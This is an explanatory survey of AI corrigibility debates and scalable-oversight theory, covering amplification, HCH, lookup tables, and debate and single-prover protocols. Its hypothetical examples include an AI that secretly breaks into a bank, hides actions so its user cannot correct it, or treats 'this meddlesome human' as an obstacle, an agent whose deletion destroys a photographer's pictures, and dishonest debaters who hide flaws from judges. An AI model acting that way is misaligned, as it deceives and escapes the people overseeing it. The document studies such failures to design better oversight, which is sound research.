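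Yudkowsky doubted that developers could rely on corrigibility learned from examples, because a system might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people and then behave in extreme ways later. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, rather than be a principle that the agent might later reinterpret. He gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance. He also granted that an agent that has to learn corrigibility can fail to learn it properly, and that the basin of attraction around corrigibility doesn't protect against that failure.

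Max Harms accepted part of the argument in *0. CAST* (2024). He agreed that an almost corrigible AI would help its makers to improve it, but didn't expect corrigibility to appear by itself in systems trained to satisfy people's local preferences, and wanted developers to make it the only goal. Harms has since written that the image of a basin hides a serious difficulty, because a small change to a mind can make it much more or less corrigible, and a slightly more corrigible mind may need a quite different design. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* criticises both his and Christiano's versions of the image. Another sceptic pointed out that nobody has a way to measure corrigibility, since it depends partly on why an agent did something. Without one, trainers may not be able to tell whether a change has made a system more or less corrigible.

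Steven Byrnes has always rejected amplification as a way to build powerful AI, but in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) he defends the idea of an agent guided by approval. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest and admires an honest man called Hugh. Alex could win Hugh's praise with a trick, but he imagines Hugh disapproving of the plan and drops it. An AI might likewise reject plans to deceive its supervisor. Byrnes sees two obstacles. The AI would consider too many plans for a real supervisor to judge, so a learned stand-in would have to judge them, and its verdicts might differ from the supervisor's. The stand-in might also be unable to judge a plan for futuristic technology that the supervisor has never heard of.

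### Wei Dai's use of the word

Christiano awarded half of his prize money to Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about alignment, for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. In the discussion that followed, it became clear that the two had meant different things by "corrigibility".

Christiano's definition of corrigibility had seemed to Dai to require at least nearly human skill at understanding the user and noticing ambiguity, because the assistant is supposed to clarify its user's preferences and keep the user in control. Christiano meant an assistant that does these things as well as it can, however limited its ability. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI breaks into the user's bank undetected. It does this because it doesn't know that the break-in is against the user's morals. Christiano called this a failure of competence.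 The AI would be incorrigible if it had hidden the break-in because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it.

Christiano said that Dai had responded reasonably to what Christiano had published, that the 2017 essay was unclear, and that the whole subject was still "pretty muddy". Dai added a note to his argument warning readers about the difference, and asked how corrigibility differed from alignment. Christiano answered that an AI could be aligned without being corrigible if it pursued its user's long-term values so effectively that it took control away from the user in the short term. His intuition was that corrigibility implies alignment.

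An overseer who can no longer understand the user isn't corrigible in Dai's sense, but may still be in Christiano's, because it may still be trying to help. Even then, it may not understand enough to stay in the basin where its mistakes get corrected.

### The translation argument

Dai's argument that it may not understand enough starts from a skill people can't explain:

1. A bilingual person has learned to translate from a great many examples. The knowledge is in the connections of the brain, and the only way to use it is to read a sentence and see what translation comes to mind.
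2. If no copy of this person may read a whole sentence, no copy can use the knowledge in full.
3. A person's sense of how to be helpful may work the same way. People use it when they take in a request, picture the person who made it, and decide what needs doing.
4. If the job of splitting up a request is itself split up, no copy takes in the request, so no copy can apply its full sense of how to be helpful.
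5. The remaining overseer takes words too literally. It doesn't even notice when a sentence has two meanings, because spotting this requires a deep knowledge of the language.

The loss of translation skill is hardly disputed. Christiano, who credits Dai with the example, wrote that an overseer might end up knowing no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. The third step is an analogy, and Dai's evidence for it was introspection. When he tried to be corrigible, he seemed to build a picture of the user, use it to interpret the request, and weigh the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. He could name these activities but couldn't explain how he did them.

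The system could try to relearn helpfulness from outside, by studying texts and recordings or questioning people. Dai objected that the amplified overseer would then contribute little beyond carrying out literal instructions, so developers might as well use ordinary machine learning from the start. Dai also argued that the people questioned would face the same dangers as the original overseer. Showing them a lot at once could corrupt them, and the system would then learn a corrupted version of helpfulness. If the system showed them very little, it would lose the knowledge again.

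The other possibility is to write down the rules of helpfulness. The people would then be "human transistors", as Dai put it, doing the work of a program that models the user. He asked why one wouldn't simply run that program on a computer. Christiano replied that the program might be far too slow to run directly, and that amplification and distillation could turn it into a fast system. He also thought people could do much more with small inputs than hand-written code could, but he considered this advantage less important. His main argument, about speed, would therefore also apply to a system with no people in it.

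### Christiano's replies

Christiano proposed continuing to split tasks anyway and accepting the loss. He called the result an impoverished overseer, one who can answer only the billion most common questions. He asked whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily smart by working together. If so, the group could recover some of the lost skills by learning to use dictionaries, records and human experts safely.

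Christiano and Dai tried this out on translating a sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and then says they couldn't sit still. Christiano suggested that one copy could list the likely meanings of the first part, another the likely meanings of the rest, and others could judge which pairs make sense together. Dai replied that machine translators learn from pairs of sentences without studying linguistics, whereas amplification might have to master linguistics, which could be harder than translation. If all the copies shared a mistaken idea about language, they couldn't tell from a customer's complaint about a bad translation which of their many small steps to fix. Christiano agreed that amplification fails if the smaller tasks are much harder to learn than the original one.

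He had a more modest aim for corrigibility. He hoped to find a core of reasoning that does no incorrigible optimisation as it grows, and that gradually gets better at understanding users and noticing ambiguity, even if it starts out poor at both. If amplification worked at all, he thought the core was about as likely to be explicit rules that researchers understand as a messy collection of habits learned from people.

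Good intentions wouldn't be enough to avoid incorrigible optimisation. Christiano described copies who first ask "What does the user want?" and receive a description of the user's values, V. They then ask "What behavior is best according to those values?" The second question can produce a plan to get around the user, though both sound innocent. He recommended that they instead ask what they should do, given that V is only their best guess about what the user values.

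Suppose the best guess is that a homeowner dislikes an old oak that shades the garden. Felling it is worth 10 to the homeowner if this is right and costs 1,000 if it is wrong, and asking first costs 1. A system that treats the guess as the truth gets 10 from felling the tree now and 9 from asking, so it fells the tree. If it remembers that the guess has a 5% chance of being wrong, it gets

- felling now: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5
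- asking first: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

and it asks.

According to Christiano, the system must not only allow for uncertainty but also keep in mind that V is supposed to describe the user's own values, and check the plans it makes along the way. If one of its steps is to make sure that "this meddlesome human" can't stop it, it has to recognise that the step is bad. Even for a small request, such as making the user some toast, the copies should ask for the pros and cons of the fastest way as well as what it is. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible.

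This advice is hard to follow when messages are tiny. Someone who sees the whole plan for the oak would object to sending the homeowner on a pointless errand while the tree comes down, but a copy who receives only the question "Which shop sells #1?" would see no reason to object.

### The lookup table and the overseer's manual

Saunders doubted that hiring well-meaning workers and trusting their good sense would keep HCH safe as it grew. He feared the workers might hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. He described two designs in which experts do much of the thinking beforehand.

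To build the lookup table, a safety team led by Alice writes down 100 million questions that they believe cover all of human reasoning. For each question, the team writes the smaller questions to ask and a short program that combines the answers. HCH then consults the table instead of a human. If each entry took five minutes, writing them all would take more than 4,000 working years. The table's safety would depend on the team's expertise, on proofs about the table and on tests of how it behaves.

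In the overseer's manual, Alice's team instead writes instructions for splitting up questions, and a worker called Bob studies and applies them. Saunders compared this to translating ten-word sentences. No one could list every such sentence with its German translation, but a school can train people to translate any of them. The team studies how people like Bob behave after reading the manual, trains him and checks his work. Bob may have only a few minutes per question, but the team can spend years preparing him and searching for questions that would make him go wrong.

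Low-bandwidth oversight makes the two designs more alike than they seem. If Bob can receive only a finite number of messages, and remembers nothing from one to the next, the team could record his answer to every message and use the record in his place. Saunders concluded that anyone who thinks a table couldn't do some task should doubt that a low-bandwidth person could. The table may still contain a lot of Bob's judgment, though. Recording a different person's answers might change the system's behavior a great deal, even though it wouldn't matter who looked up the entries.

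Dai objected that both designs give up one of the main attractions of amplification. The researcher Daniel Dewey had hoped that a system that learned from people how to reason would cope with problems its designers hadn't foreseen. MIRI's competing research programme, highly reliable agent design, seemed to require researchers to find and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they built the system. Amplification has the same requirement if the table has to contain all the right steps, or if Bob merely unpacks the manual.

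Saunders agreed "to some extent". With a table, the team needs a way, perhaps a very resource-intensive one, to resolve every mistake. With a manual, Bob can do part of this himself. For example, he can notice a typo in a question and answer what the writer meant, where the table might fail. The team could add misspelled versions of every question to the table, along with a thousand sanity checks, and Saunders saw this room for extra entries as an advantage over MIRI's much more compact theories. But he acknowledged that somebody still has to foresee how reasoning can go wrong, and that people who see only tiny messages can't notice much.

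### "May I delete these files?"

Suppose a photographer's disk is full and she asks an AI agent to free some space. The agent finds 600 wedding photographs that nobody has opened for two years, all of them copied in a folder called "Mirror". The agent asks its overseer, "May I delete these files?" Neither the agent nor the photographer has thought about how the folder works. Every night a program makes it match the main disk, so any photograph deleted from the disk will be deleted from the folder too.

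A free overseer with half an hour can read the request, look through the folders and check the settings. If the name "Mirror" makes them suspicious, they may find the nightly program without being instructed to look for it, and tell the agent to ask the photographer first. But they could also be too tired to look, or believe a false note among the files saying that the couple no longer want the pictures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who must approve an AI agent's every command stop paying close attention. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated system caught 89%.

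With a manual, Bob and his copies split the request into four questions:

- Did the user ask for more space? (Yes.)
- Has anybody opened the files in the past year? (No.)
- Does another copy of every file exist? (Yes.)
- Would the deletion make it harder for the user to monitor or stop the agent? (No.)

The manual allows the deletion if the answers are yes, no, yes and no. Otherwise, the agent must ask the user. Every answer is true, so the agent deletes the photographs, and by morning both copies are gone. A false note in the wedding folder would have had no effect, since none of the questions is about it. If one question had been misspelled as "Does anothr copy exist?", Bob would have understood it. He might have saved the photographs, but only if his message included the folder's name and the manual allowed him to raise a doubt. If the message had been "Does #1 also exist in #2?", he would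 have had no reason to hesitate.

The table contains the same four questions and gives the same permission. It has no entry for "anothr", but a careful team would make it send any unlisted message to the user, so the error would only delay the photographer by a minute. The table wouldn't alert the user to the mirrored folder, because every question about it is on the list. After the accident, Alice's team can add "Would deleting one copy also delete the other?" to the table or the manual, which will protect the next photographer.

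### Which parts can be rules

A rule can require a system to stop when the user says stop, keep a record the user can read, leave the user's access alone, and ask before doing anything irreversible. Christiano thought some warnings of this kind take little wisdom. He told a critic that a system doesn't need much philosophy to see that an agreement binding all its future behaviour is a serious matter, even if judging whether the agreement is good would take great sophistication.

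The manual's check for another copy was already a version of the rule about irreversible actions. The rule was sensible, but the test for applying it failed in a case its writers hadn't imagined. The same can happen with a rule against misleading the user, or one that requires the user's consent. Somebody has to see enough of the case to notice that the usual test doesn't fit, and be free to act on that. Two items on Christiano's own list, avoiding unpleasant surprises and finding out whether one has built the right AI, also depend on this. Sending unlisted messages to the user by default helps when a message looks unfamiliar, but not when a familiar message has a new meaning.

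A designer could therefore use rules for stopping, recording and asking, and let a few people see whole cases. Those people would be the most exposed to clever arguments. The designer could limit the damage by allowing them only to pause the work and refer it to the user. Somebody who misled them could then cause a delay or get them to miss a problem, but couldn't use them to replace a true answer with a false one.

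The existing power proofs don't cover a system with even this small permission. Their definition of access requires every optimal model to give the correct "yes" or "no" on every input, and a model trained with an overseer who sometimes replies "ask the user first" doesn't meet it. A proof that covers this system would need to define success so that a justified pause counts as an acceptable answer.

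## Checking whether the proof holds when the person supplies judgment

In the power proofs, one person carries out the steps of an algorithm and is also the only human whose judgment could shape the answer, although the algorithm doesn't allow them to use it. More recent proofs separate these roles by having a machine run the algorithm and pass any question its rules can't settle to a person.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher tells an AI to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical analysis. A program can do the searching and the statistics, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw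 takes judgment.

In the theory, the instructions are a Turing machine T and the person is an oracle O. T can write down a question z and receive the answer O(z) in one step, but can't inspect how the person reached it. Tᴼ(x) is the result of running T on input x with O answering its questions.

### Why the proof has to relativise

Nobody has a description of a person's judgment precise enough to calculate with, so a proof about Tᴼ can't depend on how O reaches its answers. The proof has to relativise, meaning it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever answers that oracle gives. It then covers both Ruth, who always prefers the younger patient, and Walter, who always prefers the older one.

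Some of the most famous theorems about checking powerful computers don't relativise. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a verifier with polynomial time can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single powerful prover, even one that lies. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

x and y → xy

x or y → 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

As a small example of the method, suppose the prover claims that three of the four combinations of x and y make "x or y" true. The second formula multiplies out to x + y − xy.

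1. The prover adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1 and reports the sum, x + 1. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, such as 5, so the sum should now be 6. The prover reports that the formula becomes 5 − 4y. This gives 5 for y = 0 and 1 for y = 1, which add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, such as 7, and works out x + y − xy itself. The result is −23, which agrees with 5 − 4 × 7.

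A prover that claimed four combinations would have to report a line other than x + 1 in the first step, since x + 1 doesn't give a total of four. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random x almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim. The verifier then discovers the lie in the last step. With a hundred variables, the verifier needs about a hundred such steps, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The full proof also handles "for all" and "there exists", and does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime.

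In the last step, the verifier needs the formula's value at x = 5, even though 5 is neither true nor false. Suppose part of the formula is the question "Does this study have a clear flaw?", with the study written as a string of bits. The verifier would have to ask somebody about a study whose first bit is 5 and whose second bit is 7, and no such study exists. To avoid asking, the verifier would need the person's judgment as a formula that it could rewrite as a polynomial.

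A cleverer proof can't get around this in general. With a random oracle, there are almost certainly problems that a machine with polynomial memory can solve but whose answers no single prover can prove to a polynomial-time verifier. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't apply when the verifier is a program whose code everybody has.

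The result holds again with two competing provers. In the 2018 debate proof, the debaters set every variable to 0 or 1. If the final expression contains a question for a person, the question is about an ordinary study encoded in bits, so the judge can ask it. Debate therefore reaches PSPACE with any oracle. The opponent, rather than random numbers, now exposes lies, so the proof has to assume that the two provers really compete and that one of them argues for the truth.

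### Adding judgment questions to HCH

Hubinger's proofs about HCH go through a computation step by step and use no algebra, so they can accommodate an oracle too. This extension isn't in Hubinger's post, but it needs only one new rule. The machine T gets a new state, ASK, which it enters after writing a question z on its tape. When a copy of the person receives T in this state, they read z, answer it from their own judgment and write the answer on the tape. The rest of the one-step strategy stays the same.

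Let J(z) be the person's answer to z. If every copy would give this answer, the old induction still works, and every optimal model satisfies

M(x) = Tᴶ(x)

for every input x. Weak HCH can solve any problem that a machine with polynomial memory can solve by consulting J. Strong HCH can solve any problem for which some machine that consults J is sure to halt with the right answer.

The hospital's second system fits this pattern. T asks about each of the 28 pairs of patients and counts the wins, and either Ruth or Walter supplies J. The proof that the overseer's values don't affect the optimal model doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the strategy fixes every reply. Ruth and Walter follow the same strategy, but it leaves the judgment questions to them, so their answers lead to different optimal models.

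The extension works only if questions are short, because a copy has to read z in the time available. In weak HCH the tape is already short enough. In strong HCH, T could write a question far too long to read in that time, so the theorem has to limit the length. Pointers don't remove the need for this limit, because the person can open only as much of the question as they have time for.

The proof also requires every copy to give the same answer to the same question. Suppose T sends one copy the question "Should C have priority over D?" to fill the last place, and later sends another copy the same question to decide who receives the letter of refusal. If the first copy prefers C and the second prefers D, C gets both the place and the refusal, and D gets neither. No fixed set of answers J would have produced this result.

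The one-square strategy that weak HCH uses to reach EXP fails even more easily, because different copies have to reconstruct the same judgment. Suppose T moves its head left after a "yes" and right after a "no", and the person answers "yes" nine times out of ten. One copy has to work out what is in the left-hand square at the next step, and another has to do the same for the right-hand square. Each reads the question off the tape with M's help and answers it separately. With probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the first copy answers "yes" and the second "no", so both report that the head is in their square. The opposite answers are equally likely, and then both report that it isn't. So in 18% of cases the simulated machine has two heads or none, and T's table has no rule for either.

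Training doesn't remove this variation. The loss in imitative amplification is lowest when M gives each answer as often as the person does, so an optimal M also replies "yes" nine times out of ten. A designer could send every judgment question to M as a separate message with nothing else in it, and have M always return its most likely answer, so that all the copies would get the same reply. But whoever supplied that answer in training didn't see the work around the question, which is the weakness of low-bandwidth oversight.

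### Checking a million predicted judgments with one real one

The 2018 debate proof lets the honest debater use unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted an honest debater to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They had in mind tasks such as drafting a long contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions and experts can't read every draft an AI produces in training.

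In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation, including how she predicts a person would answer each judgment question. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong. The verifier, a short program, checks only that step, by redoing it if it is a calculation or asking a real person if it is a judgment. For a computation with N steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about N log N, and the protocol uses at most one human judgment however large N is.

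If checking a contract involves a million judgments, Alice predicts all of them and a person supplies at most one. One is enough in theory because Bob has compared the rest with his own predictions and would have pointed out any that were wrong. After training, people answer no questions, and the system relies on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

People also disagree with one another, so a second protocol treats the oracle as random, as if a different person answered each question. Alice states how likely a person is to give each answer, for example that three quarters of raters would find a certain study flawed. A random number that neither debater controls then selects an answer according to those probabilities. If Bob objects to Alice's figure, the verifier polls real people. The two-headed machine can't occur here, because Alice records each answer once and all later steps use it.

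Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires T to be K-Lipschitz, which means that for any two oracles O and O′

change in the probability of T's result < K × largest change in the probability of any answer

Suppose T asks a hundred people a yes-or-no question, and each recorded answer has a 1% chance of being flipped. These errors change the expected share of "yes" answers by at most one percentage point. But if T reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even, its report is right only 57% of the time.

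The number of human judgments grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it can still be large. With the constants that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published, settling one objection takes about 20 million judgments even when K is 1. The version of the theorem that they checked by computer uses different constants.

The main restriction is on Alice, who has to write out an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. Some problems a powerful AI can solve may have no such argument of reasonable length.

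### Flaws that nobody can find

Alice could avoid writing everything out by splitting her claim into smaller ones and letting Bob choose which to examine. But a dishonest Alice can then hide a flaw where neither of them can find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose she claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims none contains a factor. Bob can show with a fast test that the number isn't prime, so he knows one of her claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

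*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives Bob the easier job of estimating how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice then picks a claim, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that claim further. She earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she got the direction right. The debate uses human judgment just once, in the last round, to test the final estimate.

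If one of q claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each claim a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 1/q², and she gains almost nothing.

An honest Alice can also lose to Bob's doubts if her argument requires many claims to all be true. To guarantee that she can win, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* requires her argument to be ρ-stable, which means that if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because most of the 99 papers on it support it. If 66 papers do, reversing the majority would require overturning 17 of them, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, overturning one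 is enough, and ρ is 50.

Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a false argument, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true arguments that are too delicate. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and it requires training to reach an equilibrium in which Bob's strategy is a best response to Alice's. Bob may also need far more computing power than Alice, because the bound on his work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten claims. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the definition of stability in the theorem's first version, which the July 2026 version corrects.

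*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, gives a simpler protocol. Bob first calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive Alice's conclusion is to errors in her claims, and she loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. If Alice reports that 66 of the 99 papers support the drug when in fact most do not, at least 17 of those 66 reports must be false. Bob picks a false one with a probability of at least 17/66, or about a quarter, without knowing anything about drugs.

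At each level of splitting, Bob finds a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ, so after d levels he has reached one with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. A person then judges the claim he has reached. If each claim splits into 99 and there are three levels, the full argument ends in 970,299 claims. With ρ = 4, each run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64, so 293 runs, with one human judgment each, catch it with a probability of at least 99%. This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

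The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better for such arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box. Bob and the judge together must ask the oracle at least about ρᵈ questions to find a flaw. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one real judgment because Bob has already gone through the whole argument using his own predictions. To beat the bound, a protocol would need some knowledge of how human judgment works internally. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anybody could "read the code" of a person closely enough to use the methods behind Shamir's theorem.

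### One prover and random checks

All these debates assume that one debater is honest and able enough to win. Chen and colleagues object that this may be unrealistic, because both AI systems might be untrustworthy or one might be much more capable than the other. They return to a single prover that may lie, and avoid the impossibility result by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its result does not change if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

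The prover lists every question T asked and the answer it received, and commits to the list with a cryptographic hash so it can't change the list later. It then proves that T's result follows from the list. This proof can use algebra because the written answers replace the oracle. The verifier then picks entries at random and asks the person those questions. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. With ε = 5%, sixty random checks would miss all the wrong answers less than 5% of the time.

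Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgment, because a result means little if it depends on a few answers from people who make mistakes. They suggest that designers could make a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. But the hospital's ranking is not robust, because changing one of Ruth's 28 replies can change who gets a place. So ε has to be less than 1/28, and the verifier would need to make about 28 checks.

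They also describe a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. This can work for a database, because someone who has all the entries can extend them to a polynomial. It won't work for a person, for the same reason that Shamir's method doesn't.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hash with rewinding, which works on software. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks it a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The prover has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. This makes the protocol faster and removes the need for cryptography, but the guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere the verifier doesn't reset.

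The experiments ran the protocol on computations that ask an oracle between 256 and 67 million questions. The oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels. The verifier asked it a median of about 76 questions, and a false result had less than a one in a trillion chance of passing. Such a small number of random checks can be this reliable only if a false result requires roughly 30% of the oracle's answers to be wrong, and most human decisions could come out wrong with fewer errors than that.

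| Protocol | Who computes | Human judgments | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Two debaters, who write out and check every step | At most one, or a number that grows with K² if people's answers vary | One debater is honest, and people could check the full argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice splits claims and Bob estimates their probabilities | One per debate, and about ρᵈ debates for a useful training signal | Alice can give a stable argument and knows the answers in it |
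| Sensitivity-based debate | Alice splits claims and Bob samples them | One per run, and about ρᵈ log n runs for an input of length n | Alice can give an argument with low sensitivity and knows the answers in it |
| Single prover with a hash | One prover, which may lie | About 1/ε | The result is ε-robust, and the prover can't break the cryptography |
| Single prover with rewinding | One prover, which may lie | About 1/ε | The result is ε-robust, and the prover remembers nothing after a reset |

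### Reading a debate is different from making a judgment

*Debate is efficient with your time* counts something else, the number of bits that a judge has to read. Its bound for a computation that a circuit can carry out is

bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

A gate in a circuit combines two bits by a rule such as "and" or "or". Suppose a circuit has 2²⁰ gates, or about a million. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits of the gate's number, Alice's value for its output and her values for its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. A circuit with a billion gates would need only about ten more.

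None of these bits is a value judgment. The judge might find that Alice has an "and" gate turning 1 and 0 into 1, which anybody who knows the rule for "and" would reject. A question such as "Should C have priority over D?" counts as a single oracle query, but the person may have to read two medical histories and think for an hour to answer it. The figure of 23 therefore doesn't measure how much human judgment a task needs. One of the open problems the paper lists is how the count changes when the judge also has to consult people about values.

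### What the oracle adds

The repair makes the theorems relevant to human values in a way the original power proofs were not. Replacing Ruth with Walter now changes the output, and the proof covers both. It can also cover an overseer who is allowed to pause the work. Suppose the oracle has a third answer, "ask the user first", and T stops and reports this answer whenever it receives it. For some inputs Tᴶ(x) is then "ask the user first", which is the correct output under the theorem. The photographer from the earlier example would still lose her pictures if T asked only the four questions in the manual, because the overseer would never hear about the folder called "Mirror".

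Whoever writes T still decides which questions to ask Ruth and how to use her answers. Suppose Ruth makes the same 28 comparisons, but T gives the places to the patients who win the fewest. The three oldest patients now get the treatment, as Walter wanted. Ruth's judgment completely determines the result, yet the system does the opposite of what she would choose. The theorem also holds for this machine, because anyone who can swap the verdicts of a machine without an oracle can swap those of a machine with one. T's writer could also leave Ruth almost no role by asking her only questions such as "Is 31 less than 74?"

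These protocols may be worst at the step that matters most for values, which is working out what a vague request means. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI describes all the debate protocols it covers as insufficient in some way and expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable step. For example, an AI might first spell out what a vague request means and then collect many pieces of evidence. The result can survive a few errors in the evidence, but a mistake about the request ruins everything that follows. The theorems for prover-estimator debate treat such steps as known to everybody, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It adds that the theorems guarantee nothing for questions with no perfect answer, where one could hope at most for the AI's honest best guess.

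The theorems for doubly-efficient debate and the single-prover protocols also treat human judgments as defining what is correct, while an algorithm does the checking, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their own model, a person who may make mistakes does the checking, and each claim is true or false whatever that person thinks.

Treating Ruth's answers as correct by definition is reasonable if the aim is to extend her judgment, but it assumes she is never wrong about what she wants. If she misreads a birth date and so prefers D to C, D gets the last place, and the protocols will reject any claim that the place should have gone to C.

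## Allowing for mistakes when people judge small pieces

If Ruth misreads a birth date and gives the last hospital place to the wrong patient, she has made a slip. She knows what she wants, and anyone who checked the records could show her the mistake. Now suppose she reads every date correctly and always prefers the younger patient, but decides a year later, after her father has needed the same treatment, that she was unfair to older patients. Checking the records would have turned up nothing, because her answers matched the values she later came to regret.

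A slip is a failure to follow a rule, get a fact right or apply one's own settled view. An error of value is an answer that accurately expresses a view the person holds at the time but would give up after more thought. People who answer judgment questions can make both kinds of mistake, but the clerks in the power proofs can only make slips, because their table fixes the right reply to every message.

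### Independent slips

Suppose Ruth answers each of the 28 comparisons correctly with a probability of 95%, and her slips are independent. The chance that all 28 are correct is

0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24

She makes 1.4 slips on average, but a single slip in any of 21 of the 28 replies would not change who gets a place. At least half the time, she makes either no slip or just one of these harmless ones, so the right three patients get the places at least that often.

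Mistakes matter more in long computations. The one-step strategy needs about a million copies in a row to run a machine for 2²⁰ steps. If each copy makes a mistake once in a million times, the chance of a chain with no mistakes is only 35%, and a single wrong verdict reaches the user. The power proofs assume that H's strategy determines what H actually does on every input, so this problem doesn't arise in them.

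Repeating each step a few times can correct independent mistakes. If three copies carry out each step and the majority decides, a step goes wrong about three times in a trillion, and the chance of any error in the whole chain falls to about three in a million. At the hospital, using three copies of Ruth per comparison would raise the chance of getting all 28 answers right from 24% to 82%, and using five would raise it to 97%. The votes must all come from copies of Ruth, because if Walter and his friends cast some of them, the majority may no longer reflect her judgment.

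### Mistakes that every copy shares

Voting can't correct a mistake that all the voters make. If the hospital writes 4 March as 03/04 and Ruth reads this as 3 April, five copies of her will read it the same way. If each of the 28 questions has a 5% chance of fooling every copy, the chance of 28 correct answers stays at 24% however many copies vote. Ruth's unfairness to the old, if it is a mistake, is also one that every copy will make.

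The problem gets worse when something chooses which questions the person judges. Suppose a person judges plans correctly 99% of the time, and a system shows them 1,000 plans to find an excellent one. Five are excellent, and the person recognises all five. They also mistake 1% of the other 995, about ten plans, for excellent, so two thirds of the plans they approve are mistakes. If a debater knows which plans the person wrongly approves and proposes only those, that share can rise to 100%, even though the person judges ordinary plans as well as before.

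### Letting one debater overwrite some answers

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI sketched a debate protocol for people who make such mistakes in unknown places. It assumes only that the mistakes are rare:

Pr[the person answers x wrongly] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from a distribution μ

Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. The protocol adds three rules:

1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks some of the questions that anyone might put to the person.
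2. R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured by μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

Bob could mark exactly the questions that the person gets wrong and correct the answers. If Alice wins whatever Bob does, she also wins in that case, so her claim holds under the correct answers. Nobody has to know in advance where the mistakes are. Irving concluded that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win in equilibrium if and only if she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors. He was less sure what happens when the debaters' power is limited, because Bob could then use only sets of questions he can describe efficiently.

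The drawback is that Alice loses some true claims. Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, so Bob may mark 100. Alice claims that most of the 250 residents who wrote to the council want a new bridge, and a person judges each letter. If 230 letters are in favour, Bob can reduce the count to 130, which is still a majority. If 200 are in favour, he can reduce it to 100, and Alice loses even though she is right.

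Irving left open which distribution of questions μ should be. It could be the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters ask, and he expected these to be very different. Debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up less than 1% of ordinary ones, so a person who is right 99% of the time in ordinary life could be wrong about nearly everything in the debate. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer all but an ε-fraction of them correctly.

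The natural distribution can also give Bob too much power. A reader of the proposal gave an example in which the person is replaced with an oracle that can determine whether any given program eventually stops, and the debate is about one particular program. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice is then unlikely to win unless she can settle the question without the oracle.

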